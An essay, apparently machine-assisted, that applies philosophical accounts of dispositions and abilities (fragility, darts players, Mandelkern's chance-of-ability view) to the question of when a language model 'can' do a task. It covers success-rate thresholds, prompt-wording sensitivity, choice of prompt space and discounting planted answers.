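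Other disposition words have an even lower threshold. A thing is breakable if it breaks in at least one possible case, so the block is breakable but not fragile. One actual breakage proves that a thing was breakable, just as winning a game proves that it was winnable, but not that it was fragile. All disposition words thus require between "at least one" case and "a few", a much narrower range than "suitable" allows.

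"Solvable" seems to work like "winnable". One correct run shows that a problem is solvable by the model, which is close to what Epoch AI means by "within reach". It doesn't show that the model solves the problem easily. Part of the disagreement over GPT-5.4 may therefore come from the word "can", which is sometimes used like "breakable" and sometimes more like "fragile".

Manley and Wasserman answered that Vetter's view is too simple for dispositions such as being disposed to sneeze when near flowers. Leaving out the flowers changes the disposition, and treating "sneezing when near flowers" as the thing that is possible includes people who have no allergy but could develop one. Vetter responds that "disposed to … when …" is largely a philosopher's phrase, so intuitions about it shouldn't carry much weight against a theory of ordinary words like "fragile". Even if that is right about "fragile",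 it doesn't help with models, because people want to know what a model does when someone asks it for something, and a proportion of all situations would include those in which nobody asks it anything.

Simona Aimar goes further than Vetter and drops proportions altogether. *Proportional dispositional predicates* (Gasparri, 2021) describes her view that all disposition words express plain possibility and differ in the manifestation. A thing is breakable if it is possible that it breaks, and fragile if it is possible that it *breaks easily*. One such possibility is enough, so there is no need to say how many cases are suitable.

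Gasparri argues against this partly by comparing how two sentences sound. "The block is not breakable, but it is possible for it to break" sounds like a contradiction. "The block is not fragile, but it is possible for it to break easily" doesn't, though it should if "fragile" meant that breaking easily is possible. Judgments like these can be unreliable, and Gasparri finds mixed results when "with little force" replaces "easily".

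In another example, engineers build a steel bridge across a valley with modest winds. If those winds strike at a certain complicated combination of places, times and speeds, the bridge will resonate and collapse. The engineers know this but build the bridge anyway because the probability is so low. They can say without contradicting themselves that the bridge might break under little force and is certainly not fragile. This example is more persuasive than the concrete block because the engineers have taken the unlikely failure into account, whereas a defender of Aimar's view could say that people ignore the block's one unlucky drop.

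Counting cases also has problems, which Gasparri illustrates with an example adapted from Aimar. A block on Earth and a block on Mars have the same physical make-up, and both break when a steel hammer hits them. An iron hammer breaks the Earth block but makes the Martian block vanish before it can break. The Earth block therefore breaks in more cases, but this doesn't seem to show that it is more fragile, since both blocks respond to the same stresses and the Martian block only lacks the chance to break when the iron hammer hits it.

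Gasparri proposes a hybrid account, in which a thing is fragile if it breaks *easily* in a sufficient *proportion* of cases. To compare two things, we look at how they respond to the same stress when nothing interferes, which leaves open whether the Earth block is more fragile. An evaluator might similarly count a model's success only if it comes within a certain number of tokens, then measure how often that happens. But this again raises the question of how large the proportion must be and what determines it, which Gasparri calls a "genuine outstanding problem".

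### Proportions of infinitely many cases

Everyone in this debate except Aimar needs to compare the sizes of infinite sets of cases. Drops vary continuously in height, angle and force, so there is no finite number of drops to divide by.

Vetter quotes an example from Manley and Wasserman about a line that runs from 1 to 100 metres. We can pair each point x between 1 and 2 metres with the point 2 + 98(x − 1) between 2 and 100, so that 1.5 goes with 51, for example. This leaves no point in either stretch without a partner, so by counting, the two stretches are the same size, although the short one seems to have fewer points. Length gives the sensible answer, that the short stretch is 1/99 of the line and the long one 98/99. Length is an example of a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets so that the sizes of separate parts add up to the size of the whole.

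A measure can assign zero to a possible event, just as a single point has zero length. If the concrete block breaks at only one exact combination of angle and force, it can break, but the proportion of drops in which it breaks is zero. So the block is breakable if the minimum standard is "breaks in at least one case", but not if it is the similar-sounding "breaks in a proportion of cases above zero".

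The proportion also depends on which measure we choose. Suppose a glass breaks whenever it falls from more than 1 metre, and we consider all heights up to 2 metres. If we give equal weight to equal ranges of height, the glass breaks in half the cases. But we could also describe each fall by the speed at which the glass lands. Speed increases with the square root of height, so a glass that falls 1 metre lands at about 71 percent of the speed of one that falls 2 metres. If we give equal weight to equal ranges of speed, the glass breaks in only about 29 percent of cases. Nothing about the glass determines whether we should use height or speed.

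Manley and Wasserman suggest two candidates for a natural measure. One is the Liouville measure. Physicists can represent the complete state of a system, meaning the position and momentum of every particle, as one point in a space with very many dimensions, and the Liouville measure is volume in that space. The other is the objective probability that a case in the set comes about. Manley and Wasserman are doubtful about both, but think a single official measure is hardly necessary because talk about dispositions is vague.

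The Stanford Encyclopedia's article treats this as a more serious problem. A case's weight is supposed to depend on several very different things, including its closeness to actuality and the context, and ordinary people who understand the word "fragile" would need some grasp of the resulting weight. Vagueness is a good reason not to care whether the glass breaks in 68 or 72 percent of cases, but a poor one when the choice is between 50 and 29 percent and the threshold is 40.

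To avoid having to find a measure, Vetter replaces the infinite set of cases with a finite sample, chosen to vary as much as possible. In her example, Ann gets angry whenever anyone shouts at her, however slightly, but never otherwise. Betty sometimes gets angry when people shout at her, stare at her or politely tell her to wait, or when she doesn't get the dessert she wanted. Even if they are angry about equally often overall, most people would call Betty more irascible, because many more things make her angry. Betty also scores higher on a varied sample. If it has equal numbers of these four kinds of case, and she gets angry in half of each, she scores 50 percent and Ann scores 25 percent.

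The scores depend on what we count as a different kind of case. If we divide shouting into shouting at home, at work, in the street and on the phone, there are seven kinds, and Ann now scores 57 percent to Betty's 50. Vetter would reply that rival samples need to agree only roughly, and only in cases where people have firm intuitions. People have firm intuitions about tempers, but often not about what a new model can do.

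A benchmark is a sample of this sort, a finite set of tasks that stands in for an endless variety, so its score also depends on how its makers divided up the subject. Testing a model on every possible prompt with equal weight wouldn't avoid the problem, even in principle. If prompts can be any length, there are infinitely many, though they can be put in a numbered list. If they all had the same weight, the total would be zero if that weight were zero and infinite otherwise. The weights could never add up to 100 percent, so some prompts have to count for more than others.

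### Two models that average 50 percent

Suppose that model A has a success probability of one half on every task in a large set, while model B always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the others. Both average 50 percent. To say whether either of them can do this kind of task, someone could set the two thresholds that Vetter found in Manley and Wasserman's repair, one for the success probability on a task and one for the share of tasks that must reach it. The verdicts depend on both:

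| Success probability required on a task | Share of tasks that must reach it | Can A do this kind of task? | Can B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | one third | yes | yes |
| 40 percent | three quarters | yes | no |
| 90 percent | one third | no | yes |
| 90 percent | three quarters | no | no |

Neither the average nor Vetter's finer cases can distinguish A from B. For a language model, the nearest thing to a case that leaves nothing to chance is a task together with a seed, and both models succeed on half of those combinations, so they both pass or both fail any single threshold. This is a good reason to accept a second threshold, the complication Vetter wanted to avoid, because it accounts for a difference that the simpler theory misses. She could answer that the difference is still there in the finer cases, since B's successes all belong to the same tasks. That is true, but to see it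 we have to group the cases by task again and measure how often the model succeeds within each group. Cover@τ, the fraction of tasks on which the success probability is at least τ, keeps this grouping.

Users who can check the answers should prefer A, because retrying will eventually produce a correct answer to any of the tasks. Retrying doesn't help with B, but someone who knows which tasks B can handle can rely on it completely for those. An evaluator who runs each task only once may not notice any difference between A and B, but a second run of each task will reveal it.

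We may also be able to describe B without a threshold. If the tasks it solves are all algebra and the ones it fails are all geometry, hardly anyone would dispute that B can do algebra and can't do geometry. Sorting the tasks doesn't help with A, because its success rate is one half in every group.

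## One task put in many wordings, and the choice of prompt space

Someone who wants to know whether a model can add two-digit numbers could ask "What is 23 + 34?", "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" or "Add 34 to 23 and reply with the result only". These all pose the same problem, but the model may have a different success probability on each. To give one success rate for the problem, we have to choose a prompt space, meaning the set of wordings the rate covers and the weight each gets.

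Harding and Sharadin call the problem itself the query, which here is the pair of numbers 23 and 34. A prompting strategy is a function that turns each query into an input for the model. Most are templates, such as "What is x + y?" with the numbers filled in. Harding and Sharadin treat the strategy as a background condition of the test, like the lighting when a man inspects vases to tell real Ming from forgeries. A model may fail on a badly worded prompt and still be able to add, just as the man may misjudge vases in a dim room and still have the ability to tell them apart.

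### How much wording mattered to early models

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces, punctuation and the numbering of options. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten equivalent formats at random and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, but the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. On a task about recognising stereotypes, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4 to 83 percent. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points over 320 formats.

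Small changes in format also had unpredictable effects. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three formats, each one small edit away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did about a third of the time, which is what we would expect if the three results were in random order. The effect of dropping a glass is more predictable, since a glass that breaks when it falls from 1 metre will almost certainly break from 1.1 metres too. With prompts, accuracy in one format may be a poor guide to accuracy in even the most similar formats.

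Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions instead, testing 20 models on 39 tasks with about 6.5 million test instances. For most of the tasks, a language model wrote over 200 paraphrases of the instruction and an annotator removed the faulty ones. One task was to write a word without a given letter. Replacing "does not contain" with "does not have" cut Falcon-7B's accuracy from 81 to 19 percent, while the same replacement in a slightly more polite instruction raised Flan-T5-XXL's from 62 to 88 percent. On 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases ranked more pairs of models in opposite orders than in the same order.

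Running every wording on every question is expensive. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the whole distribution of scores from a small sample of runs. Their method, PromptEval, gives each template i a number θᵢ for how well it works and each question j a number βⱼ for how hard it is, and assumes that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).

In its basic version this is Rasch's model of test-takers, with the template in place of the person. If θ exceeds β by 1, the chance of a correct answer is 73 percent. The software fits θ and β to the runs it has and uses them to predict the rest. With only as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full, it could accurately estimate the distribution of scores across 100 templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. If the formula gives one template a better chance than another on one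 question, it must do so on every question, so it can't represent a wording that helps with some questions and hurts with others.

Polo and colleagues also measured the spread for 15 models. For most of them, it averaged around 10 points within a single subject. The spread was much smaller for scores averaged over all subjects, probably because a template that did badly in one subject did well in another.

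### Whether newer models are steadier

Part of the early spread came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models 12 templates and scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options. In the other method, a second language model judges whether the answer means the same as the correct one. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the second method, the standard deviation was half a point. A verifier that rejects correct answers in an unexpected form will lower p for any wording that invites that form, and the drop is due more to the verifier than to the model.

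But scoring doesn't explain all the variation between templates. When Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, 73 percent of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. They take this as evidence that templates hardly matter, but the other 27 percent were marked right under some templates and wrong under others.

Rewording the questions gives a similar result. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, up to GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, on factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94 percent with the original wordings and 90 percent on average across all wordings. But it got 15 percent of the problems right in some wordings and wrong in others, and the smallest Qwen 3 model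 did so on 48 percent. Average accuracy doesn't show these changes because a model that loses ten questions and gains ten others keeps the same score.

Flips like these can exaggerate the change in p, because Faghih and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Suppose an answer depends on one token, and the only possibilities are the right token and a single wrong one. If the right token has a probability of 51 percent in one wording and 49 percent in another, greedy decoding goes from always right to always wrong, although p for sampled outputs barely changes.

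A model can also answer consistently across paraphrases and still be inaccurate. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on five paraphrases of each of some 53,000 multiple-choice questions. Consistency was associated with lower accuracy among the smaller models and higher accuracy among the larger ones. On average, models changed their answers on 15 to 30 percent of questions. Most scores fell on the paraphrases, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

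Tests of more recent models mostly show small shifts in the averages. *PersistBench* (2026), which examines how models misuse stored memories, compared 50 samples with paraphrased versions. One failure rate went from 36 to 34 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68 to 76 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, where the difference was only four samples. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 paraphrased prompts, but notes that this doesn't cover arbitrary rewording. The exception is *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tests models that take in images and text and score behaviour against an instruction. Within each family, the larger models tended to be more sensitive to the instruction's wording. Letting the model reason first made GPT-5.1 steadier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less steady.

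The spread in average scores has probably shrunk since 2023 because both the models and the scoring have improved. The comparison is rough, because Sclar and colleagues measured the gap between the best and worst formats, which can only grow as more formats are tried, while most later studies compare the original wording with one or a few paraphrases. The evidence that wording has stopped mattering is much weaker for individual questions. This affects any claim that a model can solve a particular problem, since such a claim is about an individual question.

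### Ninety good wordings and ten poor ones

Suppose a problem has 100 equivalent wordings. The model succeeds with probability 0.9 on 90 of them and 0.1 on the other ten, which might be the short, careless ones that people type on their phones. If every wording gets equal weight, the success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If users choose one of the ten poor wordings 80 percent of the time, the rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The best wording gives 0.9 and the worst gives 0.1. If the model counts as able to solve the problem when its success rate is above one half, it passes under equal weights or with the best wording, but fails under the users' weights or with the worst wording.

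Equal weighting prevents anyone from picking a lucky prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it to companies that announce a new model, since an average over many paraphrases shows how well the model copes with rewording in general. But the average depends on how someone drew up the list. If we add nine variants of each poor wording, differing only in a comma or a capital letter, and the model does equally badly on all of them, there will be 100 poor wordings and 90 good ones, and the rate will fall from 0.82 to 0.48 even though the model hasn't changed. Deciding whether to weight falls by height or by speed raises the same difficulty. In practice, the weighting depends on which language model wrote the paraphrases.

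Weighting prompts by how often users send them avoids this, because splitting a wording into variants also splits its users. It also gives the test what psychologists call ecological validity, meaning that the test resembles the conditions in which people will rely on the ability. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a model that will mostly judge whether reviews of romantic comedies are favourable, and so should be tested on many such reviews. For predicting how often the public will get a right answer, 0.26 is the correct figure and 0.82 is badly misleading.

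The users' rate is an odd reading of "the model can", though, because it can change when the model doesn't. If people learn to write better prompts, and the share of poor wordings falls from 80 to 20 percent, the rate rises from 0.26 to 0.74. Harding and Sharadin would say that this is a fact about what users can do with the model. They make the same complaint about HELM, a large benchmark suite whose makers gave every model the same prompts on the grounds that prompts are a form of user behaviour. There is also no single population of users, and 0.26 describes neither the people who always write good prompts nor those who always write poor ones. Polo and colleagues therefore suggest reporting several points of the distribution over templates, with the 95th percentile standing for an expert at writing prompts, the median for typical performance and the 5th percentile for a novice. But this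 is only a guess at how users behave, since novices may not write the worst prompts in the researchers' list.

Harding and Sharadin's own account is closest to the best-prompt choice. They hold that a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when its output is an attempt at the task. This fits how we talk about Kevin, whom we would test in good light. It also suits a company that puts each customer's request into a fixed template, because the company can look for the template that works best and ignore the others. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum for this purpose, but caution that developers should check the winning template on fresh examples. Chance can inflate the best score. If 100 wordings all have p = 0.5 and each gets 20 independent trials, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will succeed 15 times or more and appear to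 have a success rate of at least 75 percent.

The more serious objection is that the maximum doesn't reflect how rare the good wording is. If only one wording in 100 had p = 0.9 and the rest had p = 0.1, the maximum would still be 0.9, though the equal-weight rate would be about 0.11. Falcon-7B showed a similar gap, finding rhymes 74 percent of the time with its best instruction and 17 percent on average. That ability may be useless to someone who doesn't know the right instruction. Mizrahi and colleagues offer a compromise that multiplies the maximum by 1 minus the gap between maximum and average, which gives Falcon 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32. This score may help in choosing between models, but it isn't the success rate of any prompt or group of users.

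"Best wording" can also mean the best wording for each question separately. Faghih and colleagues call the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording its maximum capability, and treat it as an upper limit on the model's knowledge. This standard is much weaker than requiring one template to work for the whole task. On a test with four options, a model that guessed afresh for each of six wordings would get at least one right on 82 percent of the questions. Faghih and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using questions without options. In multiple-choice tests, the wrong options need the same chance to benefit from rewording as the right one. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) rewords the options instead of the question and gives each option the score of its best paraphrase, which raised the scores of right and wrong options by similar amounts.

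The worst wording matters to people who can't control the prompt and can't tolerate a failure. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) examines whether small models are good enough for minor jobs inside larger systems. A model qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its score reaches a threshold, and the paper repeats the test in four phrasings to check whether the verdict depends on the wording. For borderline cases, it recommends that companies certify reliability across prompt variants. That standard is sensible for deciding whether to rely on a model, but too strict for deciding whether it can do a task. Failing in total darkness doesn't show that Kevin can't recognise forgeries. The standard also gets harder to meet as wordings are added. If a model has an independent 90 percent chance of success on each wording, it gets all of them right 53 percent of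 the time with six wordings, but only 12 percent of the time with 20.

The best-prompt reading of "the model can do X" seems closest to ordinary usage, provided that the people in question could find the prompt. Without that condition, the claim is true of many models that nobody could get to do the task. The condition makes the claim partly about people, which Harding and Sharadin wanted to avoid, but the listener at least learns what to expect.

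### Prompts that contain part of the answer

The best and worst choices both depend on which prompts the space includes. One of Harding and Sharadin's prompts reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that replies "57" is correct, but the reply is no evidence that it can add. Used as a fixed template, this prompt would barely raise a model's score, because 57 is the right answer for only 38 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, or about 0.5 percent. But a prompting strategy can be any function of the query, including one that computes the sum and writes it into the prompt. That strategy could succeed every time without the model doing any arithmetic.

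Harding and Sharadin exclude prompts that supply the answer by asking what best explains the output. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 in the question and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. If it is copying, its answer should match the one planted in the instruction. The evaluator has to change the question without changing the planted answer, because if both change, a model that only copies would still pass.

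Partial hints are harder to classify. Telling the model that the sum lies between 50 and 60 leaves 11 whole numbers, so a model that picks one at random will be right 9 percent of the time. We could allow the hint and require the model to do much better than 9 percent. A hint such as "try induction" may supply the hardest step of a proof without narrowing down the answer in this way. Worked examples of other problems seem acceptable. Harding and Sharadin suggest that such examples get the model to attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it is attempting that task.

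A prompt can reasonably be included in the prompt space if the person who needs the answer could have written it without already knowing the answer. A mathematician who suspects that induction will work can write "try induction", but a student who has never heard of induction can't, so the prompt belongs in the space for claims about what the model can do for the mathematician but not for the student. If the hint came from someone who had seen the solution, the accurate claim is that the model can solve the problem when given that hint.

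Someone must still choose the wordings and their weights. Polo and colleagues say that their method leaves open how to choose the set of prompts, and Mizrahi and colleagues say that the choice depends on what the evaluation is for. A company with its own template can make the choice itself, because it knows which prompt it will use. With a public claim, the developer usually runs the test and other people rely on the result. A developer that chose the prompt space after seeing the scores could report 0.9 or 0.82 when most of its users would get 0.26. The developer should publish the wordings and their weights before the test, so that users can check whether the prompts resemble their own.

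## A dart player who hits the bullseye once, and the reliability condition on ability

Choosing a prompt space determines which attempts count, but not how many of them must succeed. The philosopher Anthony Kenny held that one success is not enough. In 1976 he described a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and can't do it again. Kenny concluded that the player got lucky and never had the ability. Someone could object that one success is enough, since nobody does what they are unable to do.

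Kenny used the example to argue against the theory that "can" expresses a kind of possibility (Jaster 2020, *Agents' Abilities*). In the logic of possibility, whatever happens is possible, so a single bullseye would prove that the player can hit the bullseye. In the same logic, if it is possible that one or other of two things happens, at least one of them is possible. Kenny's counterexample is a face-down pack of cards. Anyone can pick a card that is either red or black, because every card is one or the other. But Kenny thought that someone who can't see the faces has neither the ability to pick a red card nor the ability to pick a black one.

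### A high enough proportion of attempts

On Jaster's own account, which she calls the success view, an agent is able to do something if and only if she succeeds in a large enough share of the relevant possible situations where she intends to do it. This resembles the proportional analysis of dispositions, with the intention as the stimulus condition, and Jaster acknowledges a large debt to Manley and Wasserman. Because the proportion covers possible attempts as well as actual ones, a player's past throws are only evidence of it, just as the observed rate in 1,000 runs is only evidence of p.

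The success view explains both of Kenny's examples. The hopeless player hits the bullseye on far too few of the possible throws. With the cards, someone who intends to pick red or black always succeeds, but someone who intends to pick red, or intends to pick black, succeeds only half the time. Any threshold above one half gives Kenny's verdicts. At a threshold of 40 percent, though, the same person can pick a red card and can pick a black one, so the example only works for people who think ability requires succeeding more than half the time.

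Malte Willer writes that someone who is able to do something has "a good chance at succeeding" if they try (quoted in Mandelkern, *Chance, Ability, and Control*, 2023). Jaster thinks that context determines how good the chance must be, just as it determines how tall someone must be to count as "tall". For example, a person who has driven once or twice can truthfully say "I can drive" when a car has to cross an empty parking lot, but "I can't drive" when it has to cross a crowded city.

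A darts player who misses 99 percent of the time doesn't usually count as able to hit the bullseye. But Jaster says that there may be contexts in which she does, because a bullseye is within the range of what she can do. Jaster doesn't describe such a context, but one example is a fairground stall that offers a new car for a bullseye. The stallholder would be unwise to assume that this player can't hit it. For a similar reason, an evaluator worried about a harmful ability may treat a low success rate as enough to count as having it.

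If context sets the threshold, Epoch AI and Naskręcki could both be right about GPT-5.4's one success in 11 runs. Epoch AI was asking what the model can do at all, while Naskręcki was asking what it can do reliably. This account of how people talk is plausible, but it doesn't help someone who reads "the model can do X" in a news story and doesn't know which standard the writer meant.

Abilities also differ in the quality of the successes. Jaster distinguishes reliability, which is how widely someone succeeds, from achievement, which is how well they perform. We usually judge archers by reliability, pianists by achievement and weather forecasters by both. Jaster illustrates how the two might combine with a simple formula:

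overall success rate = (m × R) + (n × A)

R is the proportion of the relevant situations in which the agent performs the action at all. A is the average quality of her performance on a scale from 0 to 1, with each failure scored as 0. The weights m and n depend on what we care about.

Suppose one model writes a working program in 90 percent of attempts, but the programs are clumsy and are rated 0.5 for quality. Another model succeeds in 60 percent of attempts, and its programs are rated 1. Their values of A are 0.45 and 0.6. If both weights are 0.5, the first model scores 0.675 and the second 0.6. If we care more about quality and set m to 0.2 and n to 0.8, the first model's score drops to 0.54, below the second's, which stays at 0.6.

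The formula doesn't fully separate quality from reliability. Because every failure counts as a zero in A, an unreliable model loses points even when m is 0. Someone interested only in quality should average over the successes alone, which gives 0.5 and 1. Jaster calls the formula a toy model and allows for other measures of achievement, such as a pianist's best performance or an emergency doctor's worst. Most tests of language models avoid the problem by deciding how good an output must be to pass and then marking each one right or wrong, so they measure only reliability.

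### The chance that Susie can hit the bullseye

Mandelkern argues that thresholds are a mistake, at least for claims about a particular occasion. His example is Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in 1,000 throws and will throw a dart at 3 pm. He thinks the chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye is obviously 0.1 percent.

People seem to treat "Susie will be able to hit the bullseye" as a claim that is very probably false but might turn out to be true. A threshold for ability could give that result only if we were unsure of her success rate, and in this example we know it. If being able to hit the bullseye required a success rate of 50 percent, we would know that Susie falls short and the chance that she is able to would be zero, while if it required only 0.05 percent, we would know that she qualifies and the chance would be 100 percent.

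Mandelkern gives similar cases. If a basketball player makes 10 percent of her free throws, there is a 10 percent chance that she can make this one. Mandelkern gets his cat into its carrier about 20 percent of the time, so there is a 20 percent chance that he can do it for the next vet visit.

People might be misreading the question and giving the chance that Susie *will* hit the bullseye, not the chance that she *can*. To rule this out, Mandelkern changes the examples so that the two chances differ. If there is only a 50 percent chance that Susie throws at all, the chance that she will hit the bullseye falls to 0.05 percent, but the chance that she can hit it still seems to be 0.1 percent. If a coach picks one of five players at random to take a free throw, there is a 2 percent chance that Ginger will score but still a 10 percent chance that she can. Hindi and French have a past tense in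 which "was able to" doesn't suggest that the person actually did it, and the speakers he consulted made the same judgments.

Paolo Santorio has suggested that "can" presupposes the agent's control, much as "he'll miss another rent payment" presupposes that the tenant has missed one before. Mandelkern replies that the question about Susie should then sound wrong, just as it sounds wrong to ask how likely a tenant with a perfect record is to miss another payment. But the question about Susie sounds fine and has a clear answer.

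Mandelkern's explanation is that "Susie is able to hit the bullseye" means something like "if Susie tries to hit the bullseye, she will". The chance that a simple "if" sentence is true is usually the chance of its second part given its first, which here is 0.1 percent. So if Susie tries and hits the bullseye by a fluke, she was able to hit it on that throw. Mandelkern also explains Kenny's cards differently. There is a 50 percent chance that the person can draw a red card and a 50 percent chance that they can draw a black one. We shouldn't assert either claim because neither is likely enough, but that doesn't make them both false.

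The evidence for this is Mandelkern's own intuitions and some informal polling, and other intuitions conflict with it. *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* (Storrs-Fox 2023) discusses an example from J. L. Austin, who imagines missing a very short putt and insists that he could have holed it in exactly those conditions. If "able" means "will succeed if he tries", Austin was wrong, because he tried and missed. A threshold view can say that he was able to hole the putt and was unlucky.

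Jaster could also account for much of what Mandelkern found. Her theory allows a reading of "able" so specific that only one possible situation is relevant. In that situation Susie either hits the bullseye or misses, so her success rate is either 100 percent or zero, and there is a 0.1 percent chance that it is 100 percent.

Mandelkern limits his argument to specific abilities, such as Susie's ability to hit the bullseye at 3 pm. He expects everyone to agree that doing something once doesn't show a general ability to do it, and he thinks general ability very plausibly requires control. Claims about what a model can do are usually general, so his argument doesn't remove the need for a threshold. But it does explain why a success rate alone sometimes seems like a complete answer. If a model has solved a problem in three of 100 runs and someone asks whether it will be able to solve it on the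 next run, "there's about a 3 percent chance" fully answers the question.

On Mandelkern's preferred version of the theory, someone is able to do a thing if there is some available action such that, if they tried it, they would do the thing. Louise is thinking of entering a lottery in which one of 1,000 tickets wins. If her options are to buy a ticket or not, the chance that she can win is one in 1,000. If each ticket counts as a separate option, it is certain that she can win, because one of the tickets is the winner.

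Users of a language model are in a similar position. A user who can only rerun the model has about a 3 percent chance of getting the right answer each time. If the user can also choose the random seed, there is almost certainly a seed that would produce the right answer, but the user doesn't know which one.

This version has an awkward result when Ann gets two packs of cards and may draw from either. The chance of a club is 1/4 in each pack, so the chance that at least one pack would give her a club is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16. Yet many people say the chance that she can draw a club is 1/4. Mandelkern suspects that the trouble comes from how people think about combinations of "if" sentences, but he admits that it may be a serious problem for the theory.

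### Failures to attempt

Jaster considers only situations in which the agent intends to act, and Mandelkern's simple version covers only those in which she tries. Storrs-Fox objects that people can also fail by not trying. In his example, Emma always gets a red sugar ball when she tries to take one, but now and then a distraction or some other mental slip stops her from trying. Her ability is imperfect because she might end up without the sugar ball, but counting successes only among attempts would make it perfect.

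Jaster's account easily handles someone who is too horrified by red sweets to try to take one. He isn't able to take one because he doesn't try in any relevant situation. Emma is harder to describe because her ability is good but imperfect. If we ignore the situations in which she tries, she has no ability, and if we include them, her success rate is 100 percent.

A model that attempts a translation in 80 percent of runs, and succeeds whenever it attempts one, has a success rate of 100 percent among attempts and 80 percent among all runs. A company that pastes the output straight into a website needs the 80 percent figure, because one page in five will have no translation.

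Storrs-Fox doesn't count every non-attempt as a failure, though. He leaves out only deliberate failures, because a professional golfer who misses a putt on purpose, to spare a friend's feelings, is no worse at golf for it. Suppose that in 100 runs the model succeeds 80 times, loses track of the request and writes a summary 12 times, and refuses eight times because it takes the text to be confidential. If a refusal counts as deliberate, we should leave out those eight runs, which makes the success rate 80 out of 92, or 87 percent. Whether a model does anything deliberately is debatable, but evaluators can usually tell a refusal from a confused response by reading the output.

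Storrs-Fox's theory starts from individual successes. A success is fragile to the extent that the agent could easily have failed, not counting deliberate failures. The agent's ability is as fallible as her *least* fragile success. A golfer who learns a trick shot that usually misses doesn't become worse at holing putts, because she can still use the ordinary shot. For language models, this supports judging a model by how it performs with the best wording of a prompt. If p is 0.9 with one wording and 0.1 with another, the model has a 10 percent liability to fail, provided the user could realistically have used the better wording. Storrs-Fox applies the theory only to specific abilities and leaves open which alternative situations are close enough to count.

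### When a model counts as trying

Attempts are also central to Harding and Sharadin's account. They hold that a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries" to do X. A model counts as trying when its output is best explained as directed at doing X. They put "tries" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models have intentions.

They include the condition about trying because a model can produce a right answer while doing something else, such as copying a 57 planted in the prompt. Their test for copying is whether the answer changes with the sum but not with the wording. This test also catches lucky picks. Suppose the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60 before it asks for 23 + 34, and the model happens to choose 57. Its answer would probably change if we replaced the plus sign with "plus", so it wasn't adding.

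UNIFORM, the program that picks every token at random, fails the test in the same way. This is a reason to deny that UNIFORM can add, whatever its success rate. Even if it produced 100 correct sums in a row by luck, none of them would count as an attempt at addition.

To evaluate a model in this way, Harding and Sharadin would run it on many queries, discard the outputs that weren't attempts, and check how reliably the rest succeed. The model that attempts only 80 percent of its translations would then score 100 percent, which is the result Storrs-Fox objects to. Harding and Sharadin could reply that Kevin doesn't lose his ability to recognise forged vases when he gets distracted. That is a good defence for a general ability, which a model can have even if it has only an 80 percent chance of translating the next page. But the defence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs. A model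 that tries once in 100 runs and succeeds has a perfect record based on one output, and Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on such records.

Because outputs are sampled randomly, a model that does add but occasionally slips might answer 57 to one wording and 47 to another. An evaluator who applied the test strictly would conclude that the model wasn't trying, because its answer changed when only the wording did. The evaluator would then throw out some mistakes the model made while trying to add, and so overestimate its success rate. Comparing many outputs for each prompt would be better. If the model is adding, 57 should remain the most common answer when the wording changes, and 58 should replace it when 23 becomes 24.

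For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input changes the correct answer, so the evaluator can't check that the output stays the same when only the wording changes. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone may not show what a model is doing, and that evaluators may have to examine its internal workings.

### Two kinds of luck

Kenny's darts player and the model that picked 57 at random were both lucky. The darts player was aiming at the bullseye but hardly ever hits it, while the model got the right sum without adding.

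A high success rate rules out the kind of luck the darts player had, but not the kind the model had. *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness* (Kikkert, 2022) gives the example of rolling a number below six with a fair die. Anyone can do this five times out of six, but every success is still luck, because the roller has no control over how the die lands. Guessing can also produce a high success rate if there are only a few possible answers. A low success rate also doesn't show that the successes were the second kind of luck, because a model that solves a hard problem in three runs out of 100 may have found a complete and valid argument each time.

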